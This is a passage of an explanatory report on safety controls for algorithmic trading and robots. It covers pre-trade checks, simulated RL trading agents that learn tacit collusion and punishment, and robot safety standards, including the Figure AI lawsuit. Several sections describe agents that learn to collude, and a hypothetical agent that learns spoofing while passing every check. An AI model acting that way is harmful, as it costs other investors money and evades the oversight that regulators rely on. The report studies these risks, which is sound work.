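In 2024, ESMA and national supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls across the EU, after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but ESMA concluded that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. According to its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Firms released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

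The weaknesses were mostly in the documentation, testing and oversight that support the controls. Some firms had outdated policies or had not recorded who was responsible for which control, and some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought their algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulations, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed them. At some firms the compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders.

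Similar problems contributed to Knight's failure. The firm's written description of its controls was incomplete, and the SEC found that this made its internal reviews worse. The FCA's findings came from ten firms' own assessments, a data request and some meetings, so they are better evidence of which controls firms have than of how those controls would perform in a crisis.

Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reported in November that the FCA had told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls. The regulator had found failures that left gaps in monitoring undetected and, as at Knight, gave banks trading positions they had not intended to take.

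### How firms say they oversee AI

FMSB, which speaks for the industry, gives the fullest account of how firms use AI in trading. It sorts the uses into three groups. Some tools only support staff, for instance by turning a client's chat message into a draft trade. The most common kind supplies an input, such as a price forecast, to a conventional trading system. In the third group, AI makes part of the trading decision, such as which exchange to use or how to split an order. FMSB's members report that no trading system runs without human supervision. FMSB recommends that every AI model have one named person responsible for its code and another for its use.

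ESMA's description of the same market, also from February 2026, makes it sound more automated. It reports that some firms use reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, "often directly with no human intervention". The two accounts are compatible if supervision means that somebody is watching and can step in, but not if it means that somebody approves each decision, which is unrealistic at these speeds.

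The regulator and the industry disagree more clearly about explanation. ESMA expects a firm to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. FMSB expects attempts to explain complex models to reach practical limits, and would rather have firms monitor the models' outputs and put independent controls around the models. FMSB's argument is strong for price forecasts, because the firm can soon compare each forecast with the actual price. Monitoring is less useful against rare failures, since a model can perform very well until the market enters a state new to the model. ESMA's approach would help there only if the explanations were accurate, which is still uncertain for large neural networks.

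FMSB concedes that highly autonomous trading agents would strain the present rules. It would be unclear how to test them or judge whether their controls were "reasonably designed", as the US rule requires.

### Who hears about failures

Anyone can read about Knight's 97 e-mails because the SEC investigated and published its findings. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note, advised other brokers to compare their controls with the order. Learning from enforcement orders is slow, since this one came more than 14 months after the failure, and it depends on a failure serious enough for a regulator to bring a case.

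Most other information stays between firms and their supervisors. Firms do not have to publish their annual self-assessments. RTS 6 requires them to report an incident to the supervisor only if it is a material breach of security. Since January 2025, a separate EU law on digital resilience has required financial firms to report major technology incidents to the authorities. Neither RTS 6 nor the Market Access Rule sets up a confidential channel for firms to share near misses.

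The FCA's review named no firms, and the regulator gave each one its feedback privately. The FCA reported using attestations, in which a firm formally assures the regulator that it is fixing a problem, but did not say how many. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, put the number at two. Confidentiality may make firms more candid with the regulator, but a competitor with the same weakness learns only what the regulator publishes.

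### Harm within the limits

Pre-trade checks work well when a malfunction inside one firm causes software to send too many orders, or orders that are too large or badly priced. They are much less effective against a system that works as built but has learned something harmful. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, argue that AI has made the existing safeguards obsolete, partly because autonomous systems could manipulate a market without any person intending it. They propose rules that cover an AI system's whole life cycle and are stricter for riskier uses. Their claim that the safeguards are obsolete is too strong for malfunctions, because an exposure limit would have stopped Knight's router whether or not it used AI, but it is more persuasive for manipulation.

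In one of FMSB's hypothetical cases, a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for good prices might learn that it gets them more often if it places large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancels them. This is spoofing, which is illegal, but each order could pass all seven checks in the table. RTS 6 requires firms to run a separate surveillance system that looks for manipulation, but its alerts may come as late as the next trading day, and the FCA found that some firms had not invested enough in their systems.

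Harm that arises from interactions between firms is even harder to catch. In the same case, two dealers' agents react to the same signal and both stop offering to trade, which makes prices jump. Neither dealer has broken a limit, because limits apply only to the orders a firm sends. The checks would also miss pricing algorithms that had learned not to undercut each other.

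## Trading algorithms that learn to collude in simulation

Trading algorithms can learn to avoid competing with each other even when each is trained only to maximize its own profit. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) demonstrated this in a simulated securities market. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement.

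### The market and its two benchmarks

In each period of the simulation, a new asset trades and then expires, like an option on its last day. Its value v is random, with an average of 1. Two informed traders, which represent firms such as quantitative hedge funds, observe v exactly, and each chooses an order size x. Noise traders place random orders unrelated to v. Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the informed and noise traders but cannot tell them apart. It sets the price p to limit both its inventory and the gap between price and value.

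In the baseline market, each unit ordered raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 2 and the noise traders happen to order nothing. The informed traders' profits, (2 − p)x, then depend on how much each of them buys:

| What the two traders do | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 and 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 and 55.6 |
| Both act as a cartel | 125 and 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 and 62.5 |
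| One leaves the cartel | 167 and 125 | 1.58 | 69.4 and 52.1 |

Both algorithms earn more if both place smaller orders, because this pushes the price up less. But each can then gain by ordering more while the other holds back, so economists expect this restraint to break down unless something sustains it. When both compete, neither can gain by changing only its own order, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

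Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the traders' average profit π falls between the competitive profit πᴺ and the cartel profit πᴹ:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of 60.8 each would score 0.75.

### The learning rule

An order can affect later profits as well as current ones, because the rival may react to the price it causes. The value V of being in state s is therefore:

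V(s) = max E[(v − p)x + ρV(s′) | s, x]

The state s is the last period's price and asset value, plus the current asset value. The maximum is over the possible orders x. E is the average outcome given s and x, used because the trader cannot see the other orders in advance. This period's profit is (v − p)x, the next state is s′, and ρ is the weight on the future, which the researchers set at 0.95.

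The traders have no model of how prices form, so they cannot solve this equation directly. Each uses Q-learning, the method in the chemist's reinforcement-learning example, to build a table of estimates Q(s, x). With 3,100 states and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each period the trader updates one of them, by the same rule as before except that ρ now reduces the weight of later profits:

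Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α [π + ρ max Q(s′, x′)]

π is the profit the algorithm has just made, x′ stands for the orders available next, and α, the weight on new experience, is 0.01. Suppose the estimate for ordering 125 is 1,000, the order earns 62.5, and the best estimate in the next state is 1,050. The term in brackets is then 62.5 + 0.95 × 1,050 = 1,060, and the new estimate is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,060 = 1,000.6.

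With steps this small, learning takes a long time. The traders begin by choosing almost entirely at random, then gradually shift to the order with the highest estimate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each market and ended a session only when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to reach that point.

### Collusion through punishment

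When noise trading is light and information-insensitive investors have a large presence, the traders learn to punish deviation. Their average score in this market was about 0.75, with profits roughly 10% above the competitive level. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation only allows orders in a narrow range around the two benchmarks. Based on the table's figures, traders who picked from that range at random would score about 0.68.

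Experiments on the trained algorithms are more convincing. Dou and colleagues forced one trader to order more than usual for a single period. That trader made a larger profit at its rival's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than normal. The researchers also disturbed the price with unexpected noise orders. A disturbance of 0.25% of a typical informed order had no effect on average, while disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similarly aggressive trading, as if the price had crossed a threshold. When the researchers retrained the traders without access to the previous price, the only sign either had of what the other was doing, collusion fell to zero.

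Q-learning contains no rule about punishment, so the researchers explain the pattern through the estimates. Large orders do well while the rival chooses at random, so both traders leave the random phase trading aggressively. These orders earn little against an equally aggressive rival, and their estimates slowly fall. Eventually small orders have the higher estimate in states where the last price moved only moderately. If both traders then place small orders, the price again moves moderately, which returns them to the same kind of state and reinforces the habit. After a sharp price move, large orders still have the highest estimate, so the traders go back to them, which works as a punishment.

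### Collusion through a shared learning error

When noise trading is heavy, punishment stops working because a trader can no longer infer much about its rival's order from the price. Profits still stay above the competitive level because both traders make the same mistake.

Suppose both traders are competing in the example above when noise traders buy 200 units. The price rises by another 0.4, which turns a profit of 56 on an order of 167 into a loss of 11. The same shock would have reduced the profit on an order of 125 by less. After a few such losses, the trader's estimate for the large order is so low that it stops choosing that order, so the estimate never recovers. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the trader keeps using an order that did well and later results correct the estimate. Because noise affects large orders more, both traders abandon them. Dou and colleagues call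 this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy.

When the researchers forced one trader to order more in this market, it earned more and its rival did not react. The trader then went back to smaller orders, although larger ones would have earned it more. The same thing happens when information-insensitive investors are scarce, no matter how little noise there is. The market maker then focuses on setting an accurate price, so the informed traders must trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and prices again carry too little information to support punishment.

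More noise in the market weakens collusion that relies on punishment but strengthens collusion that comes from learning error. Putting more weight on future profits makes punishment more effective and has little effect on the error. Adding informed traders, up to nine, generally reduces both kinds of collusion.

The evidence for the learning error is somewhat weaker. Each trader earned about 54 per period in the noisy market and would have earned about 53 by choosing at random, so it is hard to tell from profits alone whether the traders had a systematic bias towards caution or behaved almost randomly. The finding that collusion rises with noise, as the theory predicts, is stronger evidence.

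Collusion costs other investors money. In the quiet market, information-insensitive investors lost about 108 per period to the two traders, though they would have lost most of that under competition too. Both kinds of collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Regulators could not easily prevent both kinds with one rule about algorithm design. The researchers warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity might stop it from learning to punish but make the learning error worse.

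*AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, describes a follow-up with algorithms that can plan ahead. Again without communicating, these learned to push a price up together after good news and then sell to trend-following investors. Goldstein thinks this may be more worrying for regulators, because it makes prices unstable as well as less competitive.

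### Experiments with other algorithms

*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2024) reports similar behaviour in a different trading task. Two agents each had to sell a holding of the same asset by a deadline. Every sale lowered the price for both, so each had a reason to sell before the other. The agents, which used neural networks instead of a table, ended up with lower costs than competition would produce. This result does not show what kept costs low, and Lillo and Macrì suggested forcing one agent to deviate to find out.

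In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) ran that test with another learning method. They trained ten pairs of agents. Each agent had to sell 100 units over ten periods and could see past prices and its own trades but not its rival's. All ten pairs beat the competitive benchmark, though none did as well as two agents that cooperated fully. The researchers then forced one agent to make the first trade of a schedule that would have been profitable if its rival had not reacted. The rival sold faster over the next few periods and eliminated the gain in every run, at almost no average cost to itself.

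This is good evidence that punishment does not depend on Q-learning tables. However, it covers only one deviation, in a market with almost no random price movement, the same conditions in which Dou and colleagues found punishment.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) reports competitive behavior among simulated firms that quote prices to buyers and sellers. One agent, rewarded for reducing a rival's profit, captured much of the trade and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which benefits customers. However, the researchers trained one market maker first, fixed its strategy, and then trained each competitor against it separately. Agents that never learn at the same time have little chance to develop mutual restraint, and an agent rewarded for hurting its rival has no reason to. The paper shows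 that objectives and training affect the outcome, but it does not test whether two profit-seeking agents that learn together would collude.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) argues that agents using one class of learning algorithms cannot collude, which suggests that firms could prevent collusion by choosing such algorithms. The paper notes that collusion has also appeared among agents built on standard commercial language models.

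### From the simulator to a live market

A common doubt is that algorithms would take too long to learn to collude in real markets. At one trade a second during a 6.5-hour trading day, 20 million training periods would take more than three years, and the market would change long before then. At a thousand trades a second, they would take less than six hours, but 50 billion periods would still take more than eight years. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that, because learning was so slow, earlier researchers concluded that collusion was very unlikely in real markets and no concern for regulators.

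Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their algorithms in simulation before using them, so the learning need not happen in the market. The agents in Koulouris and Campajola's experiment also learned much faster, in 400,000 periods. Both points weaken the objection about speed. But the traders in these experiments learned against each other, whereas a firm's simulator contains only that firm's guess at how its rivals behave. Two algorithms trained in separate simulators might not fall into the same pattern when they meet.

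Another doubt is that the main experiment gave both traders the same algorithm with the same settings. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues say this similarity helps collusion but is not necessary for it. When they let the traders choose how quickly to forget old experience, the traders settled on less advanced settings, even though a trader could have gained by switching alone to a better one. The researchers also note that real firms may build on similar models, which could make their algorithms alike without any plan to coordinate.

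The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. Both traders observe the asset's exact value, the same conditions repeat for millions of periods, and no new competitor arrives to exploit their caution. Goldstein argues that results from algorithms should carry over to real markets better than laboratory studies of people do, because an algorithm does not behave differently in an experiment. This addresses only part of the problem, because the same learning rule can produce different behavior in a different market.

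There is very little evidence from live markets. Goldstein says that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms, so they cannot compare markets with and without learning traders. According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour, but his remark is not a measurement. Dou and colleagues also cite empirical research by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms can lead to higher prices for ordinary products. This makes the simulations more plausible, but sellers of products can usually see each other's prices, while informed traders have to infer each other's orders from a noisy market.

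Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) reports a Dutch survey of 323 institutions, in which 53% used AI or planned to within a year. Proprietary traders, who trade with their own money, were among the leading adopters. The figure covers AI of every kind, so it does not show how many firms have algorithms that learn from their own trades.

### Why the law has difficulty with learned collusion

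Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies to collusion in financial markets. But as Dou and colleagues explain, enforcement focuses on finding communication or shared intent. Regulators adopted this approach because people find it hard to sustain a cartel without talking. Two algorithms that learn separately leave no messages to find, and their owners may not know that the algorithms are colluding.

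Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. He is right about the usual meaning, and it would be unfair to treat a firm as a conspirator because its software learned to be cautious. But his objection does not answer the economic concern, because other investors get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called.

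The economist Joseph Harrington has discussed defining collusion by what firms do, specifically whether they use a scheme of reward and punishment to keep prices high. This definition would cover the traders that punish deviation but not those that share a learning error, because those never react to each other. Such collusion would also be hard to prove. Researchers exposed the punishment in simulation by forcing one trader to deviate and watching the other, which a regulator cannot easily do in a live market.

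Controls inside a firm would not reveal the problem either. Pre-trade limits would not block a colluding trader, because it sends smaller orders than a competitive one (125 units instead of 167 in the example). Its profits are good and its software has no fault, so nobody has a reason to use the stop function or report an incident. A regulator could see that something was wrong only by comparing several firms, and would still need a reliable estimate of the competitive price.

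Manipulation by a single algorithm, such as spoofing, is easier to investigate than collusion because the firm's own records show the misleading orders. Intent can still be hard to prove if the algorithm learned the tactic by itself.

### What regulators have said

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), published in April by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), warns that self-learning algorithms may discover that aggressive pricing only provokes rivals to price aggressively too, and so settle into patterns that keep prices above the competitive level. This can happen without bad intent, it says, and can raise trading costs. The AFM's 13 April statement, *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), repeated that trading systems can appear to coordinate even though the firms never consulted each other. The regulator did not claim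 to have found a case in the Dutch market.

AFM addresses the problem of intent by holding firms fully accountable for what their models do, however complex the models are. It wants firms to keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to the objective function and human interventions, and to show that safeguards still work after retraining. These records would help an investigator work out how one algorithm came to behave as it did, but they would be less useful against collusion between firms, because each firm's records might look normal. AFM recognises this gap and calls for discussion with other European regulators about whether market monitoring suits self-learning algorithms. It also asks whether authorities need new powers to act when interactions between models disrupt a market.

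FX Markets' *Dutch regulator in new push on algo manipulation* reports that the AFM, alongside the FCA, is working with academics at Oxford University on ways to identify harmful collusion among market makers' algorithms. This is probably more promising than checking one algorithm at a time, because a regulator can combine data that competing firms cannot share.

The main argument against new rules is that many firms still use simpler models under human limits. FMSB found that AI mostly supplies forecasts to conventional trading systems. A model that only predicts prices from past data does not learn how rivals respond to its orders, so it cannot learn to punish them. This is a good reason not to assume that collusion is already widespread. The argument is weaker for firms that let even a simple algorithm learn from its own trades, because the traders that learned to collude in the original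 experiment used little more than a table of numbers. Human limits would not help much at these firms unless someone also checked whether the algorithm was competing.

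## Robots with learned control and the safety standards for them

Knight Capital had no working control outside its order router that could stop the router. Factory robots have had such a control for decades. One computer moves the arm, while a separate safety channel, which that computer cannot override, measures speed, force or the distance to the nearest person and cuts power to the motors if the reading passes a fixed limit. Robot makers now have to adapt this approach to learned control, where behaviour comes from a trained model instead of hand-written rules, including in machines that walk on two legs.

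### How the safety channel works

Engineers keep the safety channel simple so that they can calculate how often it will fail. In a typical factory cell, a laser scanner watches the floor around the robot. Two processors check its readings, and either of two switches can cut the power, so one broken part does not disable the stop. The usual requirement for industrial robots has been a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, or less than 1 in 500 over a 2,000-hour working year. People can also stop the robot with emergency-stop buttons, which feed the same channel, and a technician who works beside a moving arm holds a switch that stops it if she lets go or clenches her hand.

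When the channel limits distance, the robot has to stop before a person walking towards it can reach it. The protective separation distance S is a sum of six terms:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Suppose that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption, and that the channel needs 0.1 seconds to react. The arm then brakes evenly, taking 0.3 seconds from a speed of 1 m/s and half that from 0.5 m/s. With invented but plausible values for the other terms, the sums are:

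| Term | What it covers | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | The person's movement until the arm has stopped | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Sᵣ | The arm's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Sₛ | The arm's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach before the scanner detects the person | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Zₕ | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
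| Zᵣ | Error in the arm's measured position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| S | Total | 1.86 m | 1.46 m |

The arm can run at full speed while everyone is at least 1.86 metres away, slow to half speed when somebody comes closer, and stop at 1.46 metres. Calculating these distances requires the arm's speed and braking time but not the reason for its movement, so the method works equally well whether a hand-written program or a neural network controls the arm.

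Where people and robots have to touch, the channel limits force instead. The specification estimates the peak force of a brief impact as F = v√(μk), where v is the impact speed, k is the stiffness of the body part hit, and μ combines the two moving masses through 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot). If a robot with 20 kg of moving mass hits a person's chest, which the specification models as 40 kg with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, μ is 13.3 kg and each metre per second of speed adds about 577 newtons. The limit for a brief impact on the chest was 280 newtons, which this robot reaches at 0.49 m/s. The specification gave no permitted value for brief impacts on the skull and face, so designers had to prevent them.

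### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, from ISO (2025)'s list of integration and commissioning through to decommissioning. The 2025 edition replaced one from 2011 after nearly eight years of work. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision:

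- states the requirements for safety functions explicitly, where the old edition often only implied them;
- takes in the rules for shared workspaces from ISO/TS 15066;
- sorts robots into new classes, with safety requirements and test methods for each;
- adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety.

The new edition also changed the terminology for robots that work near people. The American version replaces "cobot" with "collaborative application", as van der Hoeven (2025) explains in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. Even a gentle arm is dangerous when it holds a knife, so it makes little sense to certify the arm as safe by itself. The company that installs the robot must assess the risks of the whole task, then give the user a handbook that explains the installation's intended use and limits. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit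 Content* advises users to read the section of Part 2 that lists everything they should receive from the installer.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or law gives them force, as the EU's machinery legislation does in part. They are still more specific than anything AI developers have to follow. California lets AI developers choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, whereas robot installers use a shared formula. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for Part 2, which contains the formula.

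The standard also excludes consumer products, robots in places open to the public, and machines that lift or carry people. If a family buys a humanoid robot to help an elderly person out of bed, the standard does not apply, because the robot is a consumer product and lifts people.

### Legs, untested situations and updates

A fixed arm is usually safe without power because brakes hold its joints, but a two-legged robot falls over. It gains speed as it falls, as Karl Sims's simulated towers did. A rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, the height of Figure AI's current humanoid, hits the floor with its top moving at about 7 m/s, more than fourteen times the speed limit in the chest example. A real robot would fold at the joints and probably land more slowly.

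An alternative is to leave the power on while the robot comes to a stable stance. If that takes 1.5 seconds from a walk of 1 m/s and the other values stay the same, the separation distance grows from 1.86 to 4.38 metres, which is longer than many rooms. The formula also doesn't account for a robot that falls towards someone after it has stopped walking. The software that keeps the robot upright now has to work during the stop. If that software is a trained model, it becomes part of the safety function, and engineers can no longer calculate the function's failure rate from a few simple parts.

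Learned control raises a second problem, which also affects robots that cannot fall. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues that existing practice assumes pre-programmed movements with a worst case that engineers can write down, while a trained model may perform the same task differently each time. This objection does not apply to a separation limit based on the arm's top speed, which holds for any path the arm takes. It is much stronger for the rest of the risk assessment, which has to list what the robot might pick up, where it might put it and who might be nearby.

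Testing the model cannot easily fill this gap. If a robot runs for N hours without a harmful failure, its operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. To show a rate below one in a million per hour, the usual requirement for a safety channel, the robot would have to run for 3 million hours, or about 340 years. A fleet could do it faster. Figure had about 740 robots operating by the end of June 2026, which would need around 200 days at 20 hours a day. But the result would apply only to that version of the model and the conditions in which the robots had worked.

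Companies update their models much more often than every 200 days. An update leaves the safety channel, its limits and its certificate unchanged, but it can make the risk assessment out of date. For example, an installer might assess a robot that moves cardboard boxes, and a new model might then let it carry a kettle. European trading supervisors face the same difficulty with retrained algorithms, but they at least have guidance under which firms should consider testing again.

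### Two unfinished standards

ISO is writing a standard for robots that have to balance. According to the proposal, which the British manufacturing trade body MTA has published, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply in industry. Companies were already using balancing robots when the proposal was written.

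By June 2026 the new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft, with two more formal stages to pass before publication. It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that a person steers remotely to collect training data could fall outside it. A second part will cover installation, which is when most of the risk assessment for ordinary robots happens. A study group at the IEEE, an engineering association, has proposed measurable tests of stability and of how robots behave when they fall, according to The Robot Report.

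ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers robots in homes. A revision extends it from personal care robots to service robots generally, including commercial ones. The revision reached the final approval phase in July 2025 (ISO, 2025) and was still there in June 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard is being revised because the first edition did not sufficiently address the hazards of particular types of robot, and its requirements did not fully reflect which components manufacturers could buy.

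Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). According to the magazine's introduction, the update sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Lee makes the narrower and more convincing claim that these things are missing for hazards that arise from how a person and a robot react to each other. For instance, an old man might step back from an approaching robot, trip and break his hip, although the robot never touched him. Lee accepts that the standard mentions such hazards, including unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions by the robot, but says it leaves them to advice that nobody has to follow. The complaint about enforcement is less fair, because ISO has no power to enforce any of its standards.

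Lee also asks whose behaviour counts as normal, which affects the separation distance. The separation formula assumes people walk at 1.6 m/s, which is reasonable for factory workers, but a child may run at 3 m/s. The distance for the faster arm would then be 2.42 metres instead of 1.86. Lee points out that a home robot meets children, visitors, pets and clutter every day, and that restricting it to tidy rooms and healthy adults would remove most of its value. He adds that older people, its most likely users, have no systematic place in the groups that write the standard.

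Research has similar gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer looked at standards or cybersecurity. The review also found that standards were not keeping up with the technology.

Some governments are planning their own standards or guidelines for humanoid robots without waiting for ISO. In August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the ministry opened a week of public comment on plans for mandatory national standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety, according to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). These standards have yet to be written,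 so they set no limits yet. In South Korea, a government robotics institute and others have begun drafting safety guidelines for humanoids, while the government plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots next year, according to 김's *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* (2026).

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Until such standards exist, the safety of a humanoid depends heavily on what its manufacturer decides to test and whether managers take the results seriously. Both are at issue in a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company that builds general-purpose humanoids. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming wrongful dismissal. His allegations remain untested in court.

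According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), Gruendel alleges that he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", and that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct written complaints. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds that the claim about force refers to tests of an earlier model, Figure 02. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure rejected several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

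The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that Figure had asked him to present a safety roadmap to two potential investors, who later funded the company. He says the plan changed drastically in the month the funding round closed, and that this could look like fraud. The round valued Figure at $39 billion, about 15 times its value in early 2024 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*).

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and it disputes his allegations. Gruendel alleges in his complaint that the company cited a vague change in business direction when it dismissed him. If so, a jury may want to know why the explanation changed, but the change would not prove that Figure dismissed him because of his warnings.

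The case was still pending in March 2026, according to a summary of CNBC's *Meet Figure AI*. *Leader spotlight* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), a December profile of Figure's founder, still lists the lawsuit among the company's current issues. There appear to be no reports of a ruling or settlement.

Even a verdict might reveal little about the robots, because the court has to decide why Figure dismissed an employee and could do that without finding out how hard the robot can hit. Figure has also replaced the model he tested with one that has soft coverings, and it melted down most of the old ones in September 2026. The case is better evidence of who learns about a hazard. The public heard of the impact tests, whatever they found, only because an engineer lost his job and sued. When a manufacturer measures a dangerous force in its own laboratory and nobody is hurt, that is something close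 to a near miss, but ISO's standards do not oblige the manufacturer to tell its competitors.

### What injury records can show

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, became the first person known to have died in a robot accident. A robotic storage system was giving wrong stock readings, so he climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a transfer vehicle struck him. Branna (2021) describes a similar death in 2015 at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, where a robot crushed a 22-year-old man who was helping to set it up. Both men had entered the machine's working area to do a job that wasn't part of normal production, and fences and scanners give the least protection during such jobs.

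Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 in a federal census of workplace deaths. Most involved fixed robots that struck someone while moving under their own power, and many happened during maintenance. Other researchers found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe-injury reports to OSHA, the federal workplace regulator. Finger amputations and fractures were among the main injuries. These numbers are small for a country with hundreds of thousands of industrial robots, but they are incomplete because the severe-injury reports leave out states that run their own safety agencies. Neither Layne nor the other researchers could calculate a rate per hour of exposure.

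Nearly all of these accidents involved conventional robots, so they provide little evidence about learned control. Future records may not provide much more. An OSHA severe-injury record contains a short description and codes for the injury, the event and the object involved, but unlike the federal crash reports for automated cars, it has no code for the type of software. If a humanoid with a trained model broke a warehouse worker's arm, the record might identify the machine only as a robot. Workplace statistics would not include an injury to a customer at home.

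There is no comparable public count for humanoids. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news reports, and one of its entries covers the lawsuit. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) records an alleged hazard but no injury. The lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence of safety, since few humanoids have yet worked close to the public and nobody has a clear duty to report minor harm. China's plans might help a little, because they would require each humanoid to carry a unique, unalterable code and would set rules for tracing responsibility.

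### Permitted actions that cause harm

Some engineers would say that learned control doesn't need this much attention, because if an independent channel keeps the robot slow, weak or far enough from people, no mistake by the model can crush anyone. The industry body FMSB makes the same argument for trading. It is a good argument for most factory robots. Their main hazard is a heavy object hitting a person, which depends on the speed, force and distance that the channel measures, and the robot can usually do its job within the limits.

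In a home, the limits conflict with the robot's job more often. A robot that stays 1.86 metres from everyone cannot hand over a cup of tea, so it has to rely on force limits instead. These restrict a heavy machine to slow movements and may leave it too weak to lift a person.

The channel also cannot detect harm that involves no excessive speed, force or closeness. A student project at Carnegie Mellon gives several examples of actions that are safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Moving an arm fast is safe in empty space but dangerous beside somebody's hand, and a distance sensor can tell the two apart. Pouring water is safe over a cup but dangerous next to a power outlet. The arm moves with the same speed and force in both cases, so limits on speed or force will not prevent the dangerous one. Nor will they stop a robot from giving someone the wrong pills or leaving a hot pan where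 a toddler can reach it.

To prevent these accidents, some part of the system has to recognize what the robot is handling and who is nearby, which at present usually takes another trained model. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* quotes the researcher Robey as saying that shutting down at preset limits was often enough in the past, but that robots with AI need several layers of protection. The article also warns that these robots could inherit the weaknesses of language models. A model that checks each action might catch many mistakes, but engineers could not assign it a failure rate of one in a million per hour, and it might misread the same scene as the model it was checking.

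## Crash reporting for automated cars

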